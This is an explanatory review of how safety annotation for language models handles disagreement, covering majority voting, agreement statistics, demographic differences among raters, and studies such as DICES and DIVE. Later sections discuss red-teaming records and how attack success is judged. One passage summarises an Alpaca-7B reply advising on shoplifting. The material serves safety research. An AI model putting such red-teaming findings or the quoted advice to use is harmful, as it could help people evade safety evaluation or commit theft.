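# When safety-relevant judgments come from a minority of annotators

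## How do people's judgments of harm become training data?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn what counts as a harmful answer largely from people's judgments of examples. A developer shows a rater a user's question with one or two model replies, and asks whether a reply is safe or which of the two is better. Developers use these judgments to train models, filter their output and test them. Models now do some of the rating.

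Raters often disagree, and the usual practice is to give a reply the label that most of its raters chose. If one of three raters marks a reply as harmful and the other two pass it, the reply enters the data as safe. The outvoted judgment is a minority flag, meaning a judgment of harm that fewer than half of an item's raters share. It may be a mistake, or the rater may have noticed a real problem that the others missed.

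### From a reply to a label

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) documents the whole process for one dataset. The researchers started with questions from red-teaming, the practice of trying to make a model produce harmful output to find its faults. One question asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. Alpaca-7B, a small open model, replied with advice on distracting the employees and planning an escape route. Raters checked each question and its reply together against 14 categories of harm, including financial crime, self-harm and privacy violation. A pair counted as safe only if it carried no risk in any category.

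In a second stage, raters saw several replies to the same question and ranked them twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Under the rules, every safe reply ranked above every unsafe one for harmlessness. A wrong safety label from the first stage therefore carried over into the second unless a rater noticed and reported it.

The safe/unsafe labels trained a classifier that reads a question and reply and predicts whether the pair is harmful. The rankings trained a reward model and a matching "cost model" for harm. The reward model gives each reply a score, and later training pushes the chatbot to raise that score. Both models use the Bradley-Terry assumption that the chance of preferring one reply to another depends only on the difference between their scores. The same team of raters also judged four models' answers to 140 red-team questions as part of a safety evaluation.

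In the first release of BeaverTails, a single rater judged each question-answer pair, so there were no judgments to combine. The larger release averaged 3.34 judgments per pair. Raters agreed on the safe/unsafe label about 82 percent of the time, but they agreed on which of two replies was less harmful only 61 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

In *Aegis2.0*, a dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025), twelve raters produced at least three judgments for each conversation, and a majority vote turned these into one label. If most raters called the conversation safe, the team labeled the reply safe as well. If most called it unsafe, the team used votes from three language models to decide whether the reply itself was harmful, since the raters might have objected only to the question. A conversation flagged by only one rater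 got no second review, apart from a quality audit that covered 10 to 15 percent of the samples.

Some projects average the ratings instead, or ask a designated expert to decide. A label that such an expert sets and others treat as correct is called a gold label. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) points out that voting can give opposite labels to two sentences with the same offensive phrase if different panels rate them, even when every rater is consistent. The model is then trained on contradictory labels.

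Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, put the usual number of raters at one to five per item and argue that it often takes more than ten to capture the range of opinion reliably. According to Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, the convention of three to five came from work on machine learning in general rather than from research on evaluation. A minority flag on a panel of three always comes from one person, and no minority can appear when an item has only one rater.

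Outsiders usually cannot recover what the vote removed. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) note in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* that teams commonly merge the ratings before they release a dataset, and often leave out the identifiers that would link one rater's judgments across items. Without those identifiers, nobody can check whether the same rater keeps dissenting, or on what. The major public datasets of preferences between replies don't show where raters disagreed either, because they hold either one rater's choice or a single merged label, as Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) observe in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*.

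### Who is in the minority?

"Minority" has three meanings in this literature, and writers switch between them. It can mean the smaller side of the vote on one item, a demographic group with few members in the rater pool, or the few raters with relevant knowledge. This last group are specialists, who recognise a given kind of harm much more often than the rest of the pool.

Suppose five people rate a reply that assures a user that a common decongestant is fine to take with an older type of antidepressant, a combination that can raise blood pressure dangerously. Four of the raters are in their twenties, including one pharmacist, and the fifth is seventy. Only the pharmacist flags the reply. The pharmacist is in the minority by vote and by expertise but not by age, while the seventy-year-old, the only member of a demographic minority, votes with the majority. If the same panel rated a joke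 about frail pensioners, the lone flag might well come from the seventy-year-old. If three of the five raters were pharmacists, the specialists would win the vote on the decongestant.

Real annotator pools mix these cases. Davani and colleagues cite interviews in which raters from communities that figured in gang-related tweets drew on their own experience and labelled the tweets differently from graduate students. Such raters are rare on crowd-work platforms, so a majority vote would overrule them. Davani and colleagues also mention older adults, whose views on ageing can differ from those of the mostly younger crowd workers. Raters who know what a phrase means in their community have information that the students lack, whereas the older adults may only have a different view of what is acceptable, so protecting their votes needs a different justification.

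### Why raters disagree

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) sorts disagreement over safety labels by its source. Operational failures are mistakes in doing the task. For example, many datasets show raters a question and a reply but collect only one label for the pair, so some raters judge the reply, as asked, and others react to the question. Policy ambiguity arises when the rules can be read in more than one way. A ban on "offensive language", for instance, does not settle whether a teacher may quote it. Value pluralism arises when raters understand the task and the rules in the same way but disagree about what is harmful.

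Each source of disagreement needs a different response. Mistakes call for training and quality control, while ambiguous rules need rewriting. When annotators hold different values, someone has to decide whose views should count, and more training can't settle that. A majority vote treats all three sources alike. The sources also overlap, as Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge, because clarifying a vague rule usually requires choosing between values.

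The pharmacist's flag also shows that the majority can be wrong. All five raters understood the task, the rule against dangerous medical advice was clear, and presumably none of them wanted the user to come to harm. The pharmacist and the other four disagreed about a fact. In the scheme of Oesterling and colleagues, this is best described as an operational failure by the four who passed the reply. People who talk about "rater error" tend to assume that the outvoted rater is the one in error, but the definition doesn't require that.

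A single split vote seldom shows why the raters disagreed. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), which analyzes a hate-speech dataset with three raters per post, notes as a limitation that a 2–1 split could reflect a real difference in where people draw the line, or one person misreading the post. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) traced most disagreements about which reply is better to causes such as underspecified tasks and response style, which is evidence that simple noise is not the main cause of those disagreements.

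### What agreement statistics measure

Dataset builders usually report how far their raters agreed as one number. Raw percentages flatter. Two people who each answer "safe" nine times in ten, without reading anything, will agree 82 percent of the time. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters, and Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to larger panels. For both, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

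Correcting for chance agreement can change which set of labels looks more consistent. In *CourtGuard* (2026), a paper on safety classification, three people labelled replies to several collections of adversarial prompts. On one collection of 100, they were unanimous 92 percent of the time and kappa was 0.53. On another, they were unanimous 83 percent of the time but kappa was 0.77. This is probably because the first collection was less balanced. When nearly every reply belongs to the same category, as happens when harm is rare in a dataset, chance accounts for most of the agreement and a few split votes lower kappa sharply.

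Agreement among raters also depends on which items they label. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), people relabelled prompts that a strong safety classifier had got wrong, and 27.5 percent of the safe/unsafe labels changed. Agreement among the new raters was moderate (kappa = 0.55), as one would expect for a set with many borderline cases.

Krippendorff's alpha, like kappa, measures agreement between raters, but it works under looser conditions. It compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. According to *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, it can handle missing ratings, which Fleiss's kappa cannot. It can also weight disagreements by size, so that on a five-point scale, ratings of 1 and 5 count as a worse disagreement than ratings of 1 and 2.

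The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is meant for numerical scores. It gives the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items, rather than from differences between raters or random error. One version measures the reliability of a single rater, and another measures the reliability of the panel's average. If a single rater's ICC is 0.3, which is poor, the average of five such raters has an ICC of about 0.68. Raters can therefore disagree a good deal even when the ICC for their average is respectable.

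None of these statistics shows who dissented, in which direction, or whether they were right. A dataset can have a high kappa even if one rater repeatedly flags the same kind of harm and the other raters outvote them.

### From noise to information

For most of the history of language technology, researchers took disagreement as a sign of bad data. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, made the best-known case against this. They had asked crowds which medical relation a sentence expresses. Everyone agreed that "antibiotics are the first line treatment for typhus" expresses treatment. The crowd split over a sentence saying that people used DDT against typhus-carrying insects when antibiotics were in short supply. That sentence only hints at the relation, so the split was reasonable and carried information about the sentence. Aroyo and Welty proposed keeping the full count of answers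 for each item, and found that the pattern of answers stabilized at about 15 raters per sentence.

Their scheme still had to remove careless workers, so it marked as low quality anyone who consistently disagreed with the crowd and did not generally agree with any other worker. A lone specialist in a large pool could fail this test, though it is a sensible way to catch spam. Their medical experts did no better than the crowd overall, partly because they marked relations that they knew to be true but that the sentence did not state. That is a fault in a reading task, but judging whether a reply could hurt someone often requires knowledge from outside the text.

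In 2022 Barbara Plank, a researcher in language processing, named legitimate disagreement "human label variation" to distinguish it from misclicks and misread instructions. Xu and colleagues argue that developers should preserve this variation for its own sake, even when it doesn't improve a model. That argument works well for differences in values but poorly for the decongestant example, since there is no reason to preserve a mistaken belief that a drug combination is safe. Practice has changed less than theory. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers from 2020 to 2025, finds that the field still mostly treats disagreement as noise. It also reports a shift towards having people check labels that a model has proposed, an arrangement in which workers tend to confirm any plausible suggestion.

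### Applying a rule or giving a view

Whether a dissenting rater can be wrong depends on the instructions raters were given. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish prescriptive annotation, in which raters apply a rule written by the dataset's builders, from descriptive annotation, in which raters give their own view. A social media company enforcing its content policy needs prescriptive annotation, while a researcher studying how people see hate speech needs descriptive annotation.

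To show the difference, they divided 60 raters into three groups of 20 and gave every group the same 200 Twitter posts. The first group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful. The second used detailed guidelines to judge whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The third, a control group, answered the same question as the second group but had only a short definition.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
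|---|---|---|
| Personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Three earlier raters had split 2–1 on every post, so the two low values exaggerate how much people disagree about posts in general. The contrast between the groups is still valid because they all saw the same posts. But the experiment cannot show that the guidelines made the labels better. Aroyo and Welty had warned that increasingly detailed guidelines remove disagreement without raising quality, because they push people into choices they do not believe in. A kappa of 0.78 is evidence that raters applied a rule consistently, but if the rule has a gap, raters who follow it will consistently miss the same things.

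Under descriptive instructions, a minority flag is survey data. If one rater in twenty finds a post hateful, the finding is that about 5 percent of raters do. No expert can overrule it, because the instructions set no rule for what counts as hateful. Taking a majority vote would discard the range of views that the instructions are meant to collect. This approach is weak when only a few people rate each item. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative picture needs dozens or even hundreds of raters per item, and one flag among three gives only a very rough idea of how common a view is.

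Under prescriptive instructions, the same flag is a claim that the rule covers this item, and someone should check whether that claim is correct. If the rater misapplied the rule, the majority vote removed an error. If the other raters misapplied it, the vote stored a wrong label. If the rule can be read both ways, it needs rewriting. An expert can decide whether the rule covers the item and assign a gold label, but that label records the policy, which people may still dispute.

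Many datasets do not commit to either approach. Röttger and colleagues placed six of the 11 abuse and hate-speech datasets they reviewed somewhere between the two. Their control group suggests that raters in such datasets may behave much like people giving personal opinions. The control raters had a definition in front of them, yet they agreed no better than the raters who gave personal opinions, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts divided their raters. When only one rater flags a post in this kind of data, the flag could be a correct reading of the rule or a personal view, and there is no way to tell which from the merged label.

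## How often do a few raters flag harm that most raters pass?

Three raters are too few to show how common an objection is. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains more than a hundred judgments of each of 350 conversations, along with labels from in-house safety experts, so the majority judgment of a large crowd can be compared with the experts' gold label.

### A hundred raters on the same conversations

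DICES stands for Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety. Its larger part, DICES-990, contains 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings from raters in the United States and India. It has no gold safety labels. The comparison with experts comes from the smaller part, DICES-350.

The 350 conversations come from a collection of about 8,000 in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. Each conversation had at most five turns, and raters judged the chatbot's last reply. The researchers recruited 123 people in the United States, aiming for equal numbers from 12 combinations of age and ethnicity. All 123 rated all 350 conversations.

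Raters answered 16 questions about each conversation, covering harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and breaches of policy such as promoting a brand. A single "yes" made that person's overall rating "unsafe", so a rater who wrongly answered "yes" to one question in a hundred would call about 15 percent of harmless conversations unsafe. The rule also means that two people who both rated a reply unsafe may have objected to different things.

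Even with this low bar, just over 60 percent of the individual ratings were "safe", 33 percent were "unsafe" and 6 percent were "unsure".

The gold labels came from the staff who write the rating guidelines and oversee safety evaluations. One expert labelled each conversation and a pool of five checked the label. The gold label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34 percent of the conversations. In 30 percent the experts said unsafe and the crowd said safe, and in 4 percent the reverse was true.

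### What the 30 percent means

The 30 percent is not an estimate of how often crowds miss harm in ordinary use. Aroyo and colleagues picked the conversations so that about half would be unsafe. Taking the split as exactly half gives this breakdown:

| | Crowd majority: safe | Crowd majority: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Experts: unsafe | 30% | 20% |
| Experts: safe | 46% | 4% |

If the gold labels are right, the majority vote flagged about 40 percent of harmful conversations (its sensitivity) and about 8 percent of safe ones (its false-alarm rate).

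If the same two rates held for a stream of conversations in which only 5 percent were unsafe, 3 percent of all conversations would be unsafe to the experts but safe to the crowd, and almost 8 percent would be the reverse. The ratio of 30 to 4 therefore depends on the balanced sample, but the crowd's low sensitivity does not. That sensitivity could well be different, though, for conversations that nobody had designed to provoke a bad answer.

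The totals also allow a rough estimate of how many raters flagged the conversations that the majority passed. The majority called about 24 percent of conversations unsafe, and 33 percent of all ratings were unsafe. If every rater flagged every conversation in that 24 percent, the other 9 percentage points of unsafe ratings fell on conversations that the majority passed, and an average of 12 percent of raters (about 12 of 104) flagged each of those. If only just over half of raters flagged each conversation in that 24 percent, the average rises to 28 percent (about 29 of 104). This average includes conversations that the experts also passed, and those that the experts called unsafe presumably drew more flags.

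If 20 percent of people would flag a conversation, a random panel of three raters will produce no flags about half the time, exactly one flag 38 percent of the time, and a majority of flags only 10 percent of the time. Counting the lone flags in a dataset with three raters per item therefore misses many conversations that a sizeable minority would have flagged.

With 104 raters, chance has little effect on which side has the majority unless the raters split almost evenly. More raters of the same kind would probably not have closed the gap with the experts.

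It is harder to say whether the crowd was wrong, because the gold labels reflect the company's policy. An expert may flag a chatbot for taking a side on a controversial topic because that breaks a rule, but a member of the public who sees no problem has not overlooked any danger. Experts also rated the severity of each conversation, calling roughly a fifth "extreme" and another fifth only "debatable", so the conversations the crowd passed could include both serious harms and marginal violations.

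The results also depend on who remained in the pool. The researchers dropped 19 of the 123 raters for poor work, partly because they had finished suspiciously fast or had given every conversation the same label. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), who analysed both parts of DICES in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, describe another warning sign, which was disagreeing with other raters unusually often. Like Aroyo and Welty's filter for careless workers, this check could also flag a lone specialist. Someone inspected each flagged rater's answers by hand before removing anyone. The removals could have raised or lowered the 30 percent figure, since removing people who passed everything makes the pool look stricter and removing frequent dissenters may make it look more lenient. The public release includes the removed raters' answers, so other researchers can repeat the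 comparison with them.

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) reports on 5,219 pairs of a prompt and an AI-generated image that members of the public had submitted as unsafe. Five raters trained in safety policy judged each pair. On 78 percent of the pairs, either all five called the image unsafe or none did. On about 13 percent, one or two did, so a majority vote would have discarded their flags. As in DICES, the data were collected adversarially, so neither this 13 percent nor the 30 percent in DICES shows how often minority flags occur in ordinary use.

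### Which groups flag more?

In one DICES conversation, the user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promised to be there when the user got back. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Homan and colleagues found that 70 percent of the 23 Black raters called it unsafe, compared with 36 percent of the 25 White raters.

"Unsafe" won this vote, but a smaller panel's result would depend heavily on who was on it. At those rates, most of a panel of three randomly chosen Black raters would vote "unsafe" about 78 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for three randomly chosen White raters.

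Homan and colleagues fitted a multilevel model to about 100,000 ratings by 252 people to see whether such gaps hold across conversations. The model accounts for how strict each rater is and how risky each conversation is, and estimates how much a rater's demographics add. This avoids treating hundreds of ratings from one strict person as independent evidence, as a simple comparison of averages would.

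The results are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and 2 means the odds of a more unsafe rating are twice as high. The ratio relative to White raters was 3.1 for South Asian raters (95 percent credible interval 2.2 to 4.4), 2.3 for Indigenous raters (1.2 to 4.2), 1.1 for Black raters (0.8 to 1.7) and 0.5 for East Asian raters (0.4 to 0.8). The ratio for women relative to men was 1.25, with an interval that just included 1. Older raters gave unsafe ratings less often.

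Once the model allowed the effect of race to vary with gender and other characteristics, the effects of race alone were mostly uncertain. South Asian women still flagged more than White raters, and East Asian women flagged less. The model had no term for country, so part of the South Asian effect may be a difference between raters in India and raters in the United States.

A group's average strictness can also be a poor guide to how it rates a particular conversation. Black raters were barely stricter than White raters overall, but they flagged the lynching conversation about twice as often. Older raters were more lenient overall, yet 67 percent of the oldest group flagged that conversation, compared with 55 percent of the youngest.

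Goyal, Rosen and colleagues found the same pattern on a much larger set of items in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022). They took 25,500 comments from news sites, a third about African Americans, a third about LGBTQ people and a third about neither. Each comment received five ratings each from African American raters, LGBTQ raters and a control pool of people who were neither.

On average, the pools barely differed. The control pool's odds of rating a comment toxic were 0.96 times those of the LGBTQ pool and 0.99 times those of the African American pool, though the difference from the African American pool was not statistically significant. The gaps were largest for threats, where the control pool's odds were 0.82 times those of the LGBTQ pool and 0.71 times those of the African American pool. For insults, the control pool was slightly stricter than the African American pool.

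The pools differed much more on individual comments than in their overall averages. For about 12 percent of comments, the African American pool's average toxicity score differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale, and the figure for the LGBTQ pool was almost the same. Each pool's scores were higher than the control pool's about as often as they were lower, so these gaps nearly canceled out in the averages. Of the comments with such a gap, 71 percent mentioned an identity group, compared with about half of those on which the pools agreed exactly.

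One commenter remarked, with mock innocence, that a news story had failed to mention that the killer was black and the victims were white. All five African American raters called this comment toxic, and none of the control raters did. Another commenter wrote sarcastically that a suspect was not brown enough to count as a terrorist. All the control raters called that comment toxic, and none of the African American raters did. In a pool with few African American raters, the majority would have passed the first comment and flagged the second.

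Goyal and colleagues picked these examples from the comments with the widest gaps. With five raters on each side, some wide gaps would also appear between two pools from the same population, so the 12 percent overstates the effect of identity. But the recruiting company had first given raters a screening test with set answers and kept the top scorers. Selecting people who agree with an answer key may have made the pools more alike, even though the test avoided ambiguous examples about the two identity groups.

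Rastogi and colleagues built the DIVE dataset to study how judgments of images differ between groups. They chose 1,000 prompt-image pairs, favouring those on which earlier raters had disagreed, and recruited 637 people from 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity. Each person rated the harm of about 50 pairs on a five-point scale. A woman's score was higher than a man's with a probability of 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The figure was 0.57 for Black and White raters, and the age groups hardly differed. When raters judged how harmful other people would find the image, the figures fell to 0.52 for gender and 0.53 for Black and White raters.

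They then estimated how often a whole group would flag something that everyone else would pass. For each pair, they drew five ratings from one group and five from all the other raters, averaged each set, and repeated this 100 times. They counted a pair if, in at least half of the repetitions, the group's average was above the threshold for "unsafe" and the others' average was below it. Of the 450 pairs in the bias category, South Asian, Latinx and Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 (about 6 percent) that the other raters passed.

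Some of these cases probably reflect the views of individual raters rather than those of their ethnic groups. Each pair had about 32 ratings, or six or seven from each ethnic group. Repeatedly drawing five raters from a group of six or seven mostly selects the same people, so any random handful of raters would also disagree consistently with the rest in some cases.

### How much do people in the same group disagree?

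Overall agreement in DIVE was only 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement. To see whether groups were more united than the pool as a whole, Rastogi and colleagues divided the agreement within each group by its agreement with outsiders. The ratio was 1.04 for women, 1.12 for Black raters, and highest, at 1.39, for Black raters aged 18 to 27. Raising 0.24 by 39 percent gives only about 0.33, so people disagreed often even in the most cohesive group.

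Some groups showed no extra cohesion. In one of the datasets that *GRASP* (2023) analysed with similar measures, women agreed with each other (0.110) about as much as with other raters (0.108). Raters aged 30 to 50 agreed with each other less (0.089) than with people outside their age group (0.104).

In the DICES model, a rater one standard deviation stricter than average had about 2.5 times the odds of giving a more unsafe rating, even after accounting for demographics. The comparable odds ratio between women and men was 1.25. Demographics were still informative, and together with the phase of data collection they accounted for about 28 percent of the variation. But much about a rater's strictness remains unknown even when their race, gender, age and education are known.

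Being strict does not make someone a specialist. A rater who flags every reply will catch every harm, and a group with a lower threshold for "unsafe" will flag more replies on average without being any better at telling harmful replies from harmless ones.

Homan and colleagues came closest to measuring this when they let the effect of severity vary by rater. Their results imply that almost everyone flagged severe conversations more often than mild ones, but some raters responded to severity several times as strongly as others. This responsiveness had a close to zero correlation with overall strictness. The raters who flagged the most were therefore not noticeably better at separating severe conversations from mild ones, which suggests that counting flags is a poor way to find specialists.

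Indigenous raters stood out for how much their judgments changed with the severity of the conversation. In the model, their chance of calling a conversation unsafe rose from 20 percent when experts considered it benign to 53 percent when experts considered it extreme. For White raters, the difference was only 11 percentage points. But the study had just ten Indigenous raters, from very different peoples, and a few attentive individuals could account for much of this result.

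Severity scales add a further complication because people use them differently. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2026) develops measures of how well different demographic groups convey severity through their scores. Some raters use only the two ends of a scale, and others cluster around one or two points. The paper treats raters as responsive if they tend to give more severe violations higher scores and if their scores distinguish one level of severity from another. An image's true severity can't be observed, so the measures rely on the ratings alone.

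Suppose one rater gives mild images a 3 and severe ones a 4, while another gives them a 0 and a 4. The first rater's average is higher, even though the second distinguishes mild from severe images much more clearly. If a project averages scores and applies a fixed cut-off, as the DIVE simulation does, a group can appear to flag more harm only because its members avoid the bottom of the scale.

### When trained raters pass what the crowd flags

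In DICES the experts flagged much more than the crowd, but in DIVE the crowd flagged harm that trained raters missed. Rastogi and colleagues compared the crowd's most common score for each pair with the majority vote of the five policy-trained raters. The trained raters had passed many of the images in the bias category that the crowd considered harmful, but fewer of the violent and sexually explicit ones. Recognising a stereotype often takes knowledge of the group it targets, which may be why policy training helped less with bias.

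Part of this reversal comes from how the researchers selected the images. They favoured pairs that the submitter had called "unsafe" and most of the trained raters had not. The trained raters' majority flagged 53 percent of pairs in the original collection but only 24 percent in DIVE. This selection was bound to make the trained raters look lenient, but it does not explain why the crowd sided with the submitters on so many of the disputed bias images. The cause could be either the crowd's lack of policy training or its more varied backgrounds. Rastogi and colleagues could not separate the two because they had no demographic information about the trained raters.

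## What do red-teaming records show about disagreement over harm?

Suppose the pharmacist from the earlier example is red-teaming a chatbot. The pharmacist asks about the decongestant because the combination is dangerous, gets a reassuring answer and marks the attack as a success. Three reviewers then read the conversation, see polite and plausible advice, and pass it. The attack counts as a failure by majority vote, even though the only person who knew what to look for judged it a success.

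Attackers and reviewers can disagree about harm because attackers also judge the results of their own attacks. Attackers know which harm they were after, and some pick a topic because they know it well, while reviewers have only the transcript. The DICES conversations were also adversarial, but that study compared a crowd with the company's experts and left out the attackers. Being better informed doesn't make attackers reliable, though. After working hard to get a bad answer, they may be quick to count a borderline one as a success, and they may know which harm to ask for without knowing whether the answer could cause it.

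### How far did reviewers agree with attackers?

The best-known early record is Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), which collected 38,961 attacks by 324 crowdworkers in the United States. Before each attack, workers briefly described what they intended to try. Afterwards, they rated how well they had succeeded in making the assistant say something bad, from 0 ("not successful") to 4 ("very successful"). The researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined. Ratings clustered at both ends of the scale, and workers reported success about 35 percent of the time.

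The attackers' judgments also directly trained a reward model for harmlessness. At each turn, the worker chose the more harmful of two replies, and nobody else voted on the choice. About 50 workers produced about 80 percent of the attacks, so a small group's sense of harm had a large influence on the reward model.

To check whether other people agreed with the self-ratings, the researchers randomly sampled 500 attacks on each of two versions of their largest model. Three reviewers rated each transcript on the same five-point scale.

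| Raters compared | Scale | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker and three reviewers | Five points | 0.32 |
| Attacker and three reviewers | Success (3 or 4) or not | 0.49 |
| Three reviewers only | Success (3 or 4) or not | 0.55 |

Ganguli and colleagues interpret these results as "poor to fair agreement" on what makes an attack successful. That slightly understates the 0.55, which is moderate agreement by a widely used convention. The 0.32 is low partly because Fleiss's kappa treats ratings of 3 and 4 as a complete disagreement, just like ratings of 0 and 4.

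Agreement rose when the researchers left out the attacker's ratings. Three of the six possible pairs among the four raters include the attacker. If the overall kappa is roughly the average across pairs, kappa was about 0.43 between an attacker and a reviewer, compared with 0.55 between two reviewers. Attackers may have known something the reviewers didn't, or they may have overrated their own success. The kappa values can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't show who gave the higher ratings.

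Judging some attacks also required expertise. Ganguli and colleagues point out that it takes knowledge of weapons or chemistry to tell whether instructions for making a bomb or a drug are dangerous, and they did not know whether their workers had that knowledge. They suggested giving workers a way to mark such cases.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises the same worry about lay raters in general, who may have no real opinion about the danger of technical content they lack the knowledge to judge, but rate it anyway. In the ratings it analysed, prompts with the same dangerous content but different wording sometimes received harm scores 100 points apart. These are presumably extreme cases, but if lay ratings can depend so heavily on wording, approval from three reviewers is weak evidence that a technical answer is safe.

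### What counts as a successful attack?

Reviewers may also disagree because nobody has told them what counts as a successful attack. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 red-teaming papers. Only five had their own definition of harm, and 23 had none. Most of the others used a definition from earlier work or left the decision to an automated evaluator. Just 13 of the 76 used human raters to judge harm.

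The team then ran eight automated evaluators on the same outputs. One was a list of refusal phrases, three were safety classifiers, and four were prompts asking OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge the reply. On 1,040 replies from two open models, Llama-2 and Llama-3, the measured success rate of the same attack ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 percent, depending on the evaluator. Human labels gave 4.2 percent for Llama-2 and 5.0 percent for Llama-3. The evaluators' agreement with the human labels ranged from a kappa of 0.21 to 0.81.

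The evaluators all rejected 918 of the replies and all accepted 10. They split on the remaining 112, which included 39 of the 48 replies that humans had labeled as successful attacks. Discarding the disputed replies as noise would therefore have removed about four-fifths of the harmful ones. But humans had labeled the other 73 disputed replies as harmless, so a flag from a single evaluator was not good evidence of harm.

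Some disagreements came from plain errors. For example, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. Others came from different ideas of harm. When one model answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear, two evaluators flagged it for violence and two others treated it as parody. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models would probably make fewer errors, but a better model cannot settle whether an obvious joke should count as harmful.

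The paper's first author produced all the human labels, following a criterion written after a pilot round. Wan and colleagues treat these labels as one reference point rather than as the truth. They found that applying even a written criterion depends on what the rater can check. A rater who programs can tell whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country. The attacks were automated, so no human attacker's judgment could fill such gaps.

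These errors can distort comparisons between models. A classifier from the HarmBench benchmark gave Llama-2 the higher success rate (4.4 against 1.9 percent), while OpenAI's tool gave Llama-3 the higher one (7.7 against 3.5 percent). Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain how this happens with a short formula:

reported success rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

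In their example, two models each give harmful replies half the time, and the evaluator judges about 80 percent of each model's replies correctly. On the first model, it catches 90 percent of harmful replies and wrongly flags 30 percent of harmless ones, which produces a success rate of 60 percent. On the second, those figures are 76 and 16 percent, which produces a success rate of 46 percent, so the first model looks much worse even though the two are equally unsafe.

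The formula also applies to human raters. Suppose a chatbot produces crude stereotypes about one group as often as it produces coded stereotypes about another. Raters from outside both groups will catch more of the crude ones, so their ratings will make the chatbot look safer for the second group.

### Does it help to match raters to the targeted group?

Researchers at Google built a red-teaming procedure called STAR partly to deal with this problem (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024). They had 225 people attack a chatbot in 8,360 conversations, and told each attacker which rule to make the chatbot break. For rules on hate speech and stereotypes, they also gave the attacker a group to target, defined by race, gender or both, and members of that group then judged the conversation. Medical professionals judged attacks on medical rules, and fact-checkers judged attacks involving public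 information.

The paper gives two reasons for matching. People who have lived with a stereotype may recognise it more easily, and they arguably have the best claim to decide what offends their group. They could have that claim even if they were no better than others at spotting the offence.

Two raters scored each conversation on a four-point scale, from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't", and explained their choice in writing. If their scores were two or more steps apart, an arbitrator with the same kind of background read the conversation and both explanations, then added a third rating and a written reason. All three ratings stayed in the record.

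To test the effect of matching, the team also had people outside the targeted group rate some of the conversations. The table gives the share of ratings in which the rater said the chatbot had definitely or probably broken the rule.

| Rule | In-group raters | Out-group raters | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 50% | 41% | below 0.01 |
| Stereotypes | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |

For the two rules together, the paper gives 45 percent for in-group raters and 39 percent for out-group raters. The 39 percent figure is lower than both of the rates it should combine, so the published numbers probably contain an error. Only 17 percent of the conversations had raters of both kinds, so the comparison is largely between different conversations. The evidence for a gap is fairly good on hate speech, but there is no clear difference on stereotypes, where experience might seem most useful.

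The raters' written explanations also differed between groups. In-group raters more often objected when the chatbot only alluded to their group or when it repeated a "positive" stereotype. Out-group raters more often objected when the chatbot let a user's offensive remark go unchallenged, and they were more willing to accept a conversation because it contained a refusal or disclaimer. A difference in strictness alone would not produce this pattern. Weidinger and colleagues describe the in-group ratings as more sensitive, but they had no independent gold label to show whether the extra flags were correct.

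Matching did not make raters agree; Krippendorff's alpha was 0.50 across all raters. Some of the disagreement arose because the instructions did not specify whether a fictional story containing stereotypes "promotes" them. Most arbitrators partly agreed with each rater and weighed the two arguments instead of picking a side.

Under the arbitration rule, two raters could reach opposite verdicts without an arbitrator seeing the case, because "probably broke the rule" and "probably didn't" are only one step apart. The attackers also recorded whether they thought the chatbot had broken the rule, but their answers did not affect which cases went to arbitration. If both raters missed a harm that the attacker had noticed, no arbitrator reviewed the conversation.

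*PluriHarms* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that demographics are the right thing to match on. Raters' demographic and psychological traits explained only about 7 percent of the variation in harm ratings, and race was not among the demographic predictors its model selected. But that analysis tests whether some kinds of people give higher ratings in general, not whether people are better at recognising attacks on their own group, which STAR relies on.

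### What have later studies added?

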